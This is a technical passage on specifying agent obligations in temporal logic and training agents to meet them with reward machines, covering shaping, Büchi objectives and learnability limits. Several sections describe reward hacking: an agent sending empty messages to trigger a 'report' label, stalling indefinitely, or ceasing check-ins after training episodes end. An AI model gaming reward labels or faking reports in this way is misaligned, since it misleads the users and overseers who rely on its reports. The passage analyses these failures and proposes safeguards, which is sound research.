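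If the report is late, a further duty can apply. Philosophers call a duty that arises only when another is breached a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, find several in that law, such as the duty of a provider whose high-risk AI system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. They note that the standard logic of "ought" runs into contradictions in such cases. LTL avoids these because it describes only what happens, so G(overdue implies F≤1h notify) is one more response property. In another of their examples, the second duty falls on a different party: an authority must act when a body it supervises fails. This also suits agents, because the program that runs an agent can report that it is late even when the agent is stuck in a tool call and cannot do so.

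### Letting a language model write the formula

Few users will write LTL themselves, so a language model may have to translate their instructions. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem through its possible actions, starting state and goal. Turning one sentence into one formula is a different task, so the figures say little about how often a model would translate "report within an hour" correctly. They are also weak evidence, because Dantas and colleagues give seven of the survey's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, as each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

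Accuracy in translating requirements into temporal logic varies widely. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, cite an earlier system, NL2CTL, that translates into a logic of branching futures. A model trained for that task got 46.4% right, and a model given only instructions and examples got 2%. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six newer general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on linear temporal logic. Each model translated 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and the resulting 450 formulas were judged by hand. They conclude that such models, without special training, are good enough to be useful as assistants in a process that people still supervise. Fifteen requirements are too few to show which kinds of obligation the models mistranslate, and stronger models have appeared since.

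Errors are hard to spot because a wrong formula usually looks as plausible as a right one. For example, "not done W report" is valid LTL and differs from the intended formula by one letter. Asking the model several times helps only partly, because it can make the same mistake each time. Newcomb and Ochoa measure consistency as the share of pairs of attempts that agree, so four identical formulas out of five score 0.6 (six of the ten pairs match), while five identical wrong formulas score 1. Experts also make mistakes, and about ten of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues collected were clearly wrong.

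The designer can have the model show which phrase produced each part of the formula, so that the user can correct a single part. NL2Spec, another system that Newcomb and Ochoa describe, does this. The designer can also have the model choose a pattern and fill in its blanks, then test the result on a few short runs whose verdicts are obvious. A user who cannot read LTL can still say whether an agent that works forever without reporting has done its job.

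### A specification for the backup agent

The log has one state per minute, even when the agent is stuck, so F≤60 means "within 60 minutes".

| Element | For the backup agent |
|---|---|
| Debtor | the agent, including for work it hands to other agents |
| Creditor | the user who sent request r |
| Trigger | asked(r): the program that receives messages records the request |
| Fulfilment | report(r): a message that names the failed job and gives either the cause, with the log line that shows it, or the causes ruled out so far |
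| Release | released(r): the user or the operations team withdraws the request |

A check-in counts only if it names something the agent has done since the last one. The proposition *open* is true from the minute a request arrives until its report or release, and stays true while any request is outstanding. The rules are then:

1. G not delete
2. G(asked(r) implies F≤60 (report(r) or released(r))), for every request r
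3. GF≤9(checkin or not open)

The first is a prohibition, the second is a response with a deadline, and the third is a recurrence that applies only while the agent owes someone a report. In each run below, the user asks at minute 0.

| What happens next | No deletion | Report | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ins at 8, 17 and 26, report at 30 | kept | kept | kept |
| A check-in every 9 minutes, no report | kept | broken at 60 | kept |
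| Silence, then a report at 30 | kept | kept | broken at 9 |
| Check-in at 8, then a tool call hangs | kept | broken at 60 | broken at 18 |
| Report at 4, a log file deleted at 6 | broken at 6 | kept | kept |
| The user withdraws the request at 5 | kept | kept | kept |

The second rule still applies when a question goes unanswered, because the agent can always report the causes it has ruled out. As with the earlier 200-step deadline, a separate entry, G(asked(r) implies F(report(r) or released(r))), keeps an unsent report due after minute 60.

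## Reward machines: training an agent on tasks that must be completed

A precise specification does not make an agent act on it. Reinforcement learning might, if someone first turns the obligation into a reward. The obvious choice is to pay 1 at every step where *report* is true, but consider these two runs:

- {asked} {} {report}
- {} {} {report}

Two runs end with the same step, in which the agent sends a report. In the first run the report answers a request, and in the second nobody asked for it. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so the agent gets the same reward for both reports. If that reward is 1, the agent can collect reward by sending unwanted reports. If it is 0, the agent has no reason to answer requests.

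Researchers call a reward *non-Markovian* if it depends on earlier events in this way. A designer could put the whole history into the state, and a language-model agent's context window comes close to that. But the history keeps growing, and the only fact in it that matters here is whether a request is open.

### A machine for the backup agent

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps track of such facts and pays out the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple one over a set P of propositions as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

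- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the start state.
- F is a set of terminal states, in which the task is over.
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F gives the next machine state. (2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P, so the input is whichever propositions are true at this step.)
- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward, a number.

A separate labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the propositions that are true after the agent takes action a in state s and reaches s′.

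For the backup agent, P contains *asked*, *report* and *done*. The machine starts in *idle* and moves to *owed* when a request arrives. Its terminal states are *reported* and *quit*.

| Machine state | True at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | asked | owed | 0 |
| idle | not asked | idle | 0 |
| owed | report | reported | 1 |
| owed | done, without report | quit | −1 |
| owed | neither | owed | 0 |

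The agent receives a reward of 1 for reporting while the machine is in *owed*. An unprompted report leaves the machine in *idle* and earns no reward. The table below shows the total rewards for three runs with a discount factor of 0.99. The last column includes a penalty of 0.02 for every step that ends with the machine in *owed*.

| Run | Trace | Total reward | Total with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
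| Finished | {asked} {} {checkin} {report} | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Stalled | {asked} {} {} {} … | 0 | −1.98 |
| Stopped early | {asked} {} {done} | −0.98 | −1.00 |

In the first column of totals, stalling scores higher than stopping early, so an agent that cannot find the fault would learn to keep looking forever. The charge reverses that order, but it also sets an implicit deadline, even if the designer wanted to avoid choosing one. If the report is n steps away, carrying on is worth 3 × 0.99ⁿ − 2 and quitting at once is worth −1, so the agent does better to quit whenever the report is more than 109 steps away.

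The machine also records only whether a request is open, so if a second request arrives before the first is closed, one report closes both. Tracking ten numbered requests separately takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each combination of open and closed, and no finite machine can track an unlimited number. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave tasks that need such counting to future work, which would add an external memory. A machine without terminal states can reward a task that never ends, such as checking in, but what learning can guarantee there is a separate question.

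### How learning uses the machine

The policy chooses its action from the pair (s, u), where s is the agent's own state and u is the machine's. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form an ordinary decision problem with the same expected rewards, so any standard learning method applies. One such method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a. After each step, it moves that estimate towards

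r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

This treats the machine as a black box, although the trainer knows its rules. Suppose the agent writes a good report while the machine is in *idle* and gets a reward of 0. The trainer can look up the reward for the same step in *owed*, which is 1, and give the learner that experience as well. It does this for every machine state after every step, so the agent learns how to report before anyone has asked. In the paper's example, an agent that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office wanders into the office empty-handed. With plain Q-learning, the agent learns only that the office is a bad place to find coffee, but with the added experience it also learns how to get to the office.

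Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this replay still converges to an optimal policy if each estimate has its own table entry and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learner must also be able to use experiences that its current policy did not produce. A language-model agent may gain less from the replay because its context already shows whether anyone has made a request, so pairing a context that contains no request with the state *owed* describes a situation that never arises.

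The group first proposed reward machines in 2018, with a separate value estimate for each machine state, and added automatic reward shaping in 2019. The 2020 paper introduced the single shared estimate described above. In its experiments on grid worlds and continuous control, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and ended with better policies. The shared estimate did slightly better than the separate ones when neural networks replaced the table. The paper also describes a hierarchical method that learns one skill for each transition of the machine. This method can settle on a worse solution because each skill finishes its own stage as fast as possible. For example, it fetches coffee from the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

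*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, in which an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with a reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and took 27 steps, while agents without one averaged 0.20 and took 926. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and the results are noisy. Without a machine, agents scored 0.18 on the smallest grid and 0.97 on the next size up. The machine also rewarded partial progress, so the comparison does not show how much its memory alone helped.

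### Paying for partial progress

An agent that explores at random may never reach a reward that comes only at the end of the task. Rewarding intermediate stages can help, but it can also teach the agent to stop at one of them.

This happened in another experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues. A cart had to balance a pole while it moved to region A on the left and then to region B on the right, where it had to stay. It earned 1 per step for balancing, 2 per step once it had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the trained agents reached A and stayed there, for a total of around 800. Moving on to B would have earned them about 3,000, but they never discovered this. The researchers then added a second machine that in effect set a deadline for leaving A, by ending any episode in which the cart stayed left of centre for 300 steps in a row. With it, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

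*Potential-based shaping* avoids paying for the stall in the first place. The trainer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward. Say the backup machine has an extra state, *ready*, which it enters when the agent finds the cause of the fault. Let Φ be 0.5 in *owed*, 0.8 in *ready* and 0 in the terminal states.

| Step | Added reward |
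|---|---|
| stays in owed | −0.005 |
| owed to ready | +0.292 |
| stays in ready | −0.008 |
| ready to reported | −0.8, on top of the reward of 1 |

An agent that finds the cause and then stalls gets the bonus of 0.292, but loses 0.008 on each step it stalls. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards over a run, the potentials from successive steps cancel, leaving only −Φ of the first state. The extra rewards therefore lower the return of every run that starts in *owed* by exactly 0.5, whether the agent reports, quits or stalls, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999.

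Cutting a run short can leave the cancellation incomplete. If training stops each run after 200 steps, an agent that stalls in *ready* keeps a shaping reward of 0.8 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.11, unless the trainer sets the potential to zero at the cut-off.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem. This helps only if the agent sometimes triggers the machine's events. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) tested potentials based on the machine state alone with a simulated robot that had to open drawers and lift boxes. The robot scored 0 on all three tasks because random movements almost never open a drawer and pick up a box.

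### Machines from language and images

Someone still has to write the machine and supply the labels. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the labels from recorded runs in which each state was marked with propositions such as "at a red object" or "box lifted". The agent could then compute its own rewards for any machine over those propositions. A second set of networks estimated how close a state was to making each proposition true or false. The method combined these estimates by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", which gave the agent a shaping signal between the machine's transitions.

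With this signal, the robot scored 1,538 on lifting a box and holding it up, against 736 for the best recorded run. In a grid world, the agent always visited three triangles in the required order. It also learned to repeat that circuit, the closest of these tasks to a recurrence property, and scored 5.36 against 3 for the best recorded run. The episodes were finite, so the score can't measure whether the agent would repeat the circuit forever. Agents scored zero or less on all seven tasks when trained with networks that had learned to predict the reward for each whole task instead of for single propositions.

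General-purpose models can take over more of this work. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from a sentence, and a vision-language model labels what each image shows. The language model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' version in 114 of 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect. The trained agents beat every baseline without a reward machine on all 12 tasks. For example, they put a cube into a drawer in 87% of episodes, while none of those baselines managed more than 6%. But Parac and Ardon trained these agents with machines that experts had written, so the experiments don't test the whole process from sentence to behaviour.

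*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each proposition a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far and "always" the lowest. For the backup agent, a report that names the failed job but not the cause might count as 0.6. The paper compares graded rewards with true/false ones in 12 standard environments, using a measure of task completion that the agents never received as reward. Graded rewards did better in 11, though in six of those by less than three percentage points. The largest gain was on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and graded rewards scored 95% against 5%. On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, true/false rewards did better by 62% to 59%, which contradicts the paper's summary that graded rewards always match or beat them. The environments' own hand-written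 rewards beat the graded ones in nine of the 12 cases. Temporal logic may make a reward easier to read and change, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve training where a good reward already exists.

When an agent has several obligations, a trainer may also want to know which are unfinished. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) describes a method that marks every part of a formula as true, false or open after each step. If an agent must collect keys A and B and has only A, "eventually key A" is true, while "eventually key B" and the whole task are open. When the run ends, the method marks each part that is still open as true or false. To encourage exploration, Brindise and colleagues propose a reward machine that uses these marks as its states and gives reward only for patterns the agent has not produced before. They ran no learning experiments,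 so it is unknown whether this reward machine would get an agent out of a stall.

### Language-model agents

Temporal logic can also steer a language model without any training. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, let one model (GPT-4.1) choose actions while a second (o3-mini) reads the completed runs and writes rules for the next attempt. Each rule has the form

G(condition implies X(a certain action, or not that action)).

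One rule, for example, forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. A checker rejects any action that breaks a rule and prompts the first model for another action.

On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, one planner spent its time exploring and never made even a wooden tool in five runs. When rules blocked it from exploring until it had the right tools, it mined a diamond in all five.

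These rules are safety properties, since each constrains only the next action. They still stopped a stall, because it consisted of one recognisable action that the critic could forbid. The backup agent that always finds another log to read would be harder to catch, because each step looks new.

None of these experiments trained a language-model agent with tools on a response or recurrence property. The agents that learned from temporal specifications moved through grids, controlled simulated robots or drove simulated cars, and the language-model agent in LogicGuard did not learn. It is therefore unclear how well reward machines would work for an agent that handles messages and log files. The biggest difference is probably in the labels, because a simulator's state shows exactly whether a drawer is open, but no program has a variable for whether a user understands why the backup failed.

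### Learning to trigger the label

The machine gives its reward when the label *report* is set, whatever actually happened. Suppose the labelling function sets this label for any message to the user. An empty message at step 1 then receives a reward of 0.99, while an honest report at step 30 receives 0.74. The previous section treated such token reports as a fault in the specification. Training makes the fault worse because it searches for the quickest way to set the label. The convergence proof does not prevent this, because it guarantees the best policy for the labelled task, which here is to send the empty message.

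Even random labelling errors do a lot of damage over a long run. If the labelling function mislabels 2% of ordinary working steps as reports, independently at each step, it wrongly closes 64% of open requests within 50 steps. Parac and Ardon measured the effect on learning by flipping 2% of labels at random in a grid world. Agents that treated every label as correct fell from 99% to 55% success on one task and from 95% to 70% on another.

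The proposed remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent actually reports at a given step, and the labelling function detects 95% of real reports but also wrongly detects one on 2% of other steps. When it detects a report, the probability that the report is real is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or about 32%. The machine then gives a reward of about 0.32 instead of 1. With a fuller version of this calculation, which also uses known constraints on the environment, agents succeeded 79% and 85% of the time under the flipped labels. The method could not make up for a label that was often wrong. On a task that required closing and locking a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 53% of the time with the vision model's labels and 97% with true ones, because the model was bad at telling when the drawer and window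 were closed.

The calculation needs the labelling function's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimate from recorded runs. These rates describe only the agent's behaviour in those runs. An agent that has learned which empty messages pass as reports will produce far more of them, so the measured 2% error rate will no longer apply.

In one of Li and colleagues' baselines, a network predicted rewards for whole tasks. On the robot tasks, this baseline's agent received high predicted rewards but earned almost nothing under the true labels. Their own method did much better, but they warn that ambiguous propositions can still lead to reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend.

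Learning the labels from reward doesn't remove the problem, because the labels then depend on what gets rewarded. If a user gives a thumbs-up to every confident message, the system will learn a proposition that means "sent a confident message". *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains the labelling function and the automaton together, using only observations and rewards. In small navigation tasks, this generally beat recurrent networks, which learn their own summary of the past, although the experiments assumed that the number of symbols was known.

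For the backup agent, a designer can make the label harder to fake. A program can check that the log line quoted in a report exists and dates from the night of the failure. This catches invented lines, but a report could still quote a real line and explain it wrongly. The designer can also keep a second measure out of training, as Adalat and Belardinelli did with task completion. For instance, a person could read a random sample of reports and judge whether they explain the failure. If the training reward rises and the sampled judgements do not improve, the agent has probably learned to trigger the label. This comparison works only if nobody uses the judgements as a reward.

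## What reinforcement learning can guarantee for obligations without an end

A reward machine for a finite task can pay the agent once the task is complete. An agent that has to keep checking in, written GF checkin, never completes anything, so the trainer has to pay for something else. The obvious choice is one point per check-in. Suppose the backup agent must choose one of three channels and cannot switch later:

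- By email, it checks in once every ten steps for as long as it runs.
- By chat, it checks in at every step, but the service blocks it for good after 20 messages.
- Through a new gateway, it checks in at every step, but there is a 50% chance that the gateway never works.

| Channel | Discounted total (γ = 0.99) | Average reward per step | Probability that GF checkin holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
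| Chat | 18.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Email is the only channel that is certain to satisfy GF checkin, but it has the lowest discounted total. Chat has a higher total because discounting gives more weight to early check-ins, even if the agent never checks in again. With a discount factor of 0.999, email has the higher total, about 100 compared with 20 for chat. But if the chat service allowed 2,000 messages before blocking the agent, chat would again have the higher total, at 865.

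Averaging the reward over the whole run removes the advantage of an early burst, but the gateway still scores higher than email. A point per check-in rewards frequency, and GF checkin does not require any particular frequency. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a small grid world in which maximising the average reward leads to the same kind of gamble. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), a robot patrols four rooms, and an electrical wire blocks the short route between two of them. The robot can take a detour or try to fix the wire, but the attempt has a 1/5 chance of disabling the robot. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round, its expected discounted total is higher when it tries the repair.

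### The Büchi condition and the product

A *Büchi automaton* reads the labels of a run, as a reward machine does, but it marks some of its transitions as *accepting* instead of paying rewards. It accepts a run r if

Inf(r) ∩ F ≠ ∅,

where F is the set of accepting transitions and Inf(r) is the set of transitions that r takes infinitely often. This is the *Büchi condition*, and it covers all three liveness formulas from the running example:

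| Formula | States | Accepting transitions |
|---|---|---|
| GF checkin | one | every step with a check-in |
| G(asked implies F report) | idle, owed | every step that ends in idle |
| F report | waiting, reported | every step that ends in reported |

An unanswered request keeps the second automaton in *owed* forever, so the run takes only finitely many accepting transitions. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, and the properties that such automata can express are called *ω-regular*. Some formulas need a nondeterministic automaton, which can allow several transitions on the same input. For "from some point on, the agent asks no more questions", the learner resolves this choice by guessing when that point has come, and it makes the guess as an extra action.

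The *product* of the environment and the automaton runs the two side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's, like the pairs (s, u) for reward machines. If the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the labels of s, then action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability as it leads from s to s′ in the environment. Otherwise the probability is 0.

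If the designer knows the environment, a program can compute the best policy from the product. It finds the *end components*, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. It then maximises the probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition. That probability is 1 for email, 1/2 for the gateway and 0 for chat. Without a model of the environment, a learner cannot run this search, so it needs a reward that ranks policies the same way.

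### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues obtain such a reward by turning "infinitely often" into "reaches a certain state":

1. Add an end state t to the product. A run that enters t stays there.
2. Choose a number ζ just below 1. At every accepting transition, here every check-in, send the run to t with probability 1 − ζ and let it continue as usual with probability ζ.
3. Pay 1 for reaching t and nothing for anything else.
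4. Train the agent to maximise its probability of reaching t.

A run with n check-ins reaches t with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If the check-ins never stop, this probability tends to 1, however far apart they are. With ζ = 0.99, email scores 1, the gateway 0.5 and chat 0.18, which ranks them correctly.

Chat never satisfies the property, so its score is still too high. Hahn and colleagues prove that a policy's score is at least its true probability of success and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of check-ins before the run settles into a part of the product that it never leaves. A ζ close enough to 1 therefore ranks the policies correctly, but how close depends on the environment. If email had only a 15% chance of working and there were no gateway, an agent trained with ζ = 0.99 would choose chat. With ζ = 0.999, chat scores only 0.02, so the agent would choose email.

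In theory, any ζ between 0 and 1 works if some policy satisfies the property with certainty. In practice, a low ζ can fail, as an experiment in the same paper shows. The agent chose once between two chains of states. The wrong chain had accepting transitions at the start but eventually had none, while the right chain had none at the start but eventually had them forever. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes, because runs on the wrong chain nearly always reached t before the accepting transitions ended. It picked the right chain only when ζ was close to 1.

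A high ζ delays the reward, though. At ζ = 0.9999, a run needs 10,000 check-ins on average to reach t, which takes about 100,000 steps by email. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a reward of 1 for every check-in until the run ends. On average, this is the same as giving 1, ζ, ζ² and so on for successive check-ins, with no discount for the time between them. With ζ = 0.99, the average total is 100 for email, 50 for the gateway and 18.2 for chat. A reward of 1 per check-in therefore works as long as the discount is applied per check-in instead of per step.

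But if the agent loses no reward by letting time pass between check-ins, "wait" and "check in" have the same value whenever it can still check in later. An agent that always breaks this tie by waiting never checks in. The procrastination paradox arises from the same indifference, though this case involves no proofs or self-reference. Hahn and colleagues' software avoids the problem by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value.

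### A second discount factor

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, break the tie by adding a slight discount for waiting. Let B be the set of accepting states, here the states with a check-in. The reward R and the discount Γ both depend on the state:

| State | R(s) | Γ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| in B | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
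| not in B | 0 | γ |

The total for a run s₀s₁s₂… is

G = R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …

Both discount factors are below 1, and γ has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. Under that condition, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected total of any policy that depends only on the current product state tends to its probability of satisfying the property:

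lim v(s) = Pr(s satisfies GF B) as γ → 1.

The table compares ordinary discounting with the values that they used in their experiments. Each run starts with a check-in.

| Run | γ_B = γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| A check-in every 10 steps | 0.105 | 0.991 |
| A check-in every 1,000 steps | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| 20 check-ins, then silence | 0.182 | 0.182 |

With two discount factors, both runs that continue forever score higher than the burst. The agent still earns more for frequent check-ins, but this preference vanishes in the limit. Waiting one step now multiplies the value by 0.99999, which is enough to break the tie in an exact calculation. A neural network that estimates the values may not detect a difference of one part in 100,000.

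One of their case studies resembles a check-in duty. A simulated robot must keep returning to a baby, go back to its charger in between, and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The robot learned a policy that did this while avoiding a danger zone. The product had 940 states, and training used 100,000 episodes, each cut off after 1,000 steps.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that, above some threshold less than 1, the best policy for the reward is the best policy for the property. Like the threshold for ζ, this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

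### Why no training budget is large enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can remove this difficulty. Their standard for learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user chooses an accuracy ε and a permitted failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment, after a number of sampled transitions polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

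They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the formula is true. "Report within the first 200 steps" is finitary, but GF checkin and F report are not.

Safety properties can be unlearnable as well as liveness properties. G not delete is a safety property, but no fixed number of steps can establish that it holds. A deadline on every request, G(asked implies F≤60 report), is not finitary either, because new requests can arrive forever. All three rules in the backup agent's specification are therefore unlearnable.

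The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose the agent can check in only after a messaging service has admitted it, and it can apply with form 1 or form 2. Most applications have no effect, but each has a small probability p of producing a final decision:

| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | admits the agent for good | bans it for good |
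| Environment 2 | bans it for good | admits it for good |

In either environment, an agent that always uses the right form is certain to be admitted eventually. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Whichever form triggers the decision, it admits the agent in one environment and bans it in the other. Any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so no policy can be close to perfect in both.
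2. Until the learner sees a decision, its data are equally likely in both environments. In at least one of them, it then has at most a 50% chance of returning a good policy.
3. The probability of seeing no decision in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
4. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

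For a failure rate of 10%, the bound gives these numbers:

| p | Samples needed, at least | Chance that a million samples contain no decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 37% |
| 0.00000001 | 161 million | 99% |

Because p can be arbitrarily small and the learner does not know its value, no budget fixed in advance is enough, even if the learner can try any action in any state. To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every formula that is not finitary has a run whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For example, an agent can stop checking in after a million check-ins, or delete a file for the first time after any number of steps.

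A fixed horizon removes the problem because a rare event hardly matters within it. If p is one in a hundred million, a decision comes in only about one in 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps, so a learner that has never seen one loses almost nothing. Over an endless run, however, the decision is certain to come.

Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. All the algorithms learned given enough samples, but the number needed for a 90% chance of a good policy rose steeply as p fell. The theorem means that nobody can calculate the risk of a trained agent ceasing to check in from the amount of training alone. It does not show that the agent will stop.

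### What the weaker guarantees give up

One response is to guarantee success only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to translate any ω-regular property into a reward machine that a learner can use to maximise average reward. The machine records which transitions the agent has taken so far and computes which loops among them satisfy the property. It gives a reward of 1 for every step on a chosen loop and stops giving rewards if the agent leaves it, unless the agent discovers a new transition. A loop with a check-in every 1,000 steps therefore gets the same average reward as one with a check-in at every step. In general, the machine is exponentially large because it has to store sets of transitions.

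The learner then solves a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure rate of 1/k². The failure rates have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every successful round returns an optimal policy, but nobody can tell when that round has come. "From some round on, the policy is optimal" is itself a liveness property, and no finite amount of training can confirm it.

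Another response is to assume that no mistake is permanent. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) requires a *communicating* environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also covers only properties that remain true when any finite run is added at the start, such as GF checkin. The best achievable probability of satisfaction is then either 0 or 1. The gateway gamble disappears because the agent can always recover from a broken channel, and a point per check-in with average reward gives the right result. If the automaton can get stuck, the agent can reset it at a penalty, but how large the penalty must be again depends on the unknown environment.

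This method learns from one continuous run without restarts. Kazemi and colleagues compared it with the reachability reduction and the two-discount method, testing 200 random settings of each for 10 million steps. Without restarts, the older methods failed with every setting on many of the examples, while the new one succeeded with some settings on every example. With restarts, all three worked and none was consistently fastest. The largest example had 2,592 states. The method's assumption excludes the events that make the problem hard, such as a permanent ban or a deleted backup.

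A designer who knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can also obtain a guarantee, using a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others that Yang and colleagues cite. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the lower bound in the two-form example stays at 1,609 samples. A designer could plausibly know such a limit for a machine with known failure rates, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish one for a messaging service or a user. Yang and colleagues also cite an algorithm that reports the accuracy it has reached when its time runs out. It always gives an answer, but the reported error can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy.

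The remaining option is a fixed horizon, which keeps the full PAC guarantee but does not cover what happens after the horizon. Even this guarantee may be little use for a language-model agent, because the sample bound grows with the number of states. If each context counts as a state, contexts of only 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

### When the agent has other work to do

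An agent trained only to check in has no reason to delay. The backup agent also has to investigate. Both aims can be expressed with an *ω-regular reward machine*, which Hahn and colleagues define as a reward machine with accepting transitions. The agent first maximises its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then maximises discounted reward among the policies that achieve this.

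Even with that strict priority, the agent can delay its check-ins for a long time. Suppose each working step earns 1 and each check-in earns 0. The agent can work silently for any finite number of steps and start checking in afterwards without violating GF checkin. Working one more step before the first check-in always earns slightly more, so no policy is best, as with the report whose value kept growing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that works silently for 459 steps before its first check-in collects 99% of the possible reward in those steps.

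Maximizing average reward leads to growing gaps instead. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one state but has to visit another state infinitely often. If it spends k rewarded steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2). By increasing k after each visit, it raises its long-run average to 1 and still satisfies the property. A backup agent that followed this policy would check in after 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, and the user would soon give up on it. These policies satisfy the formula, so the remedy is to limit the gap in the specification, as the backup agent's nine-minute rule does.

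### Training with episodes of fixed length

In practice, trainers usually cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, these two agents earn exactly the same reward:

- one that checks in every ten steps forever
- one that checks in every ten steps until step 1,000 and then falls silent

Nothing in the training data favours the first agent. The nursery robot probably avoids this problem because its policy depends only on its position and the state of the automaton. Both recur constantly, so its behaviour at step 1,001 follows from what it learned earlier. A language-model agent reads a context that keeps growing, so at step 1,001 it may be in a situation that training never covered. Whether it keeps checking in then depends on how well it generalises, which none of these theorems covers.

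The cut-off also affects obligations that are still open when the episode ends. If a request arrives at step 990 and a good report takes 30 steps, the agent earns nothing for starting on it. An agent that can tell how many steps remain may learn to ignore late requests. Ending episodes at random, as in the reachability reduction, keeps the agent from predicting the end. But that reduction ends a run only at a check-in, so the episode would never end if the agent never checked in.

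Hahn and colleagues solve this in their experiments by restarting an episode when too many steps (20 by default) pass without an accepting transition. The training procedure therefore imposes a deadline that the property doesn't have.

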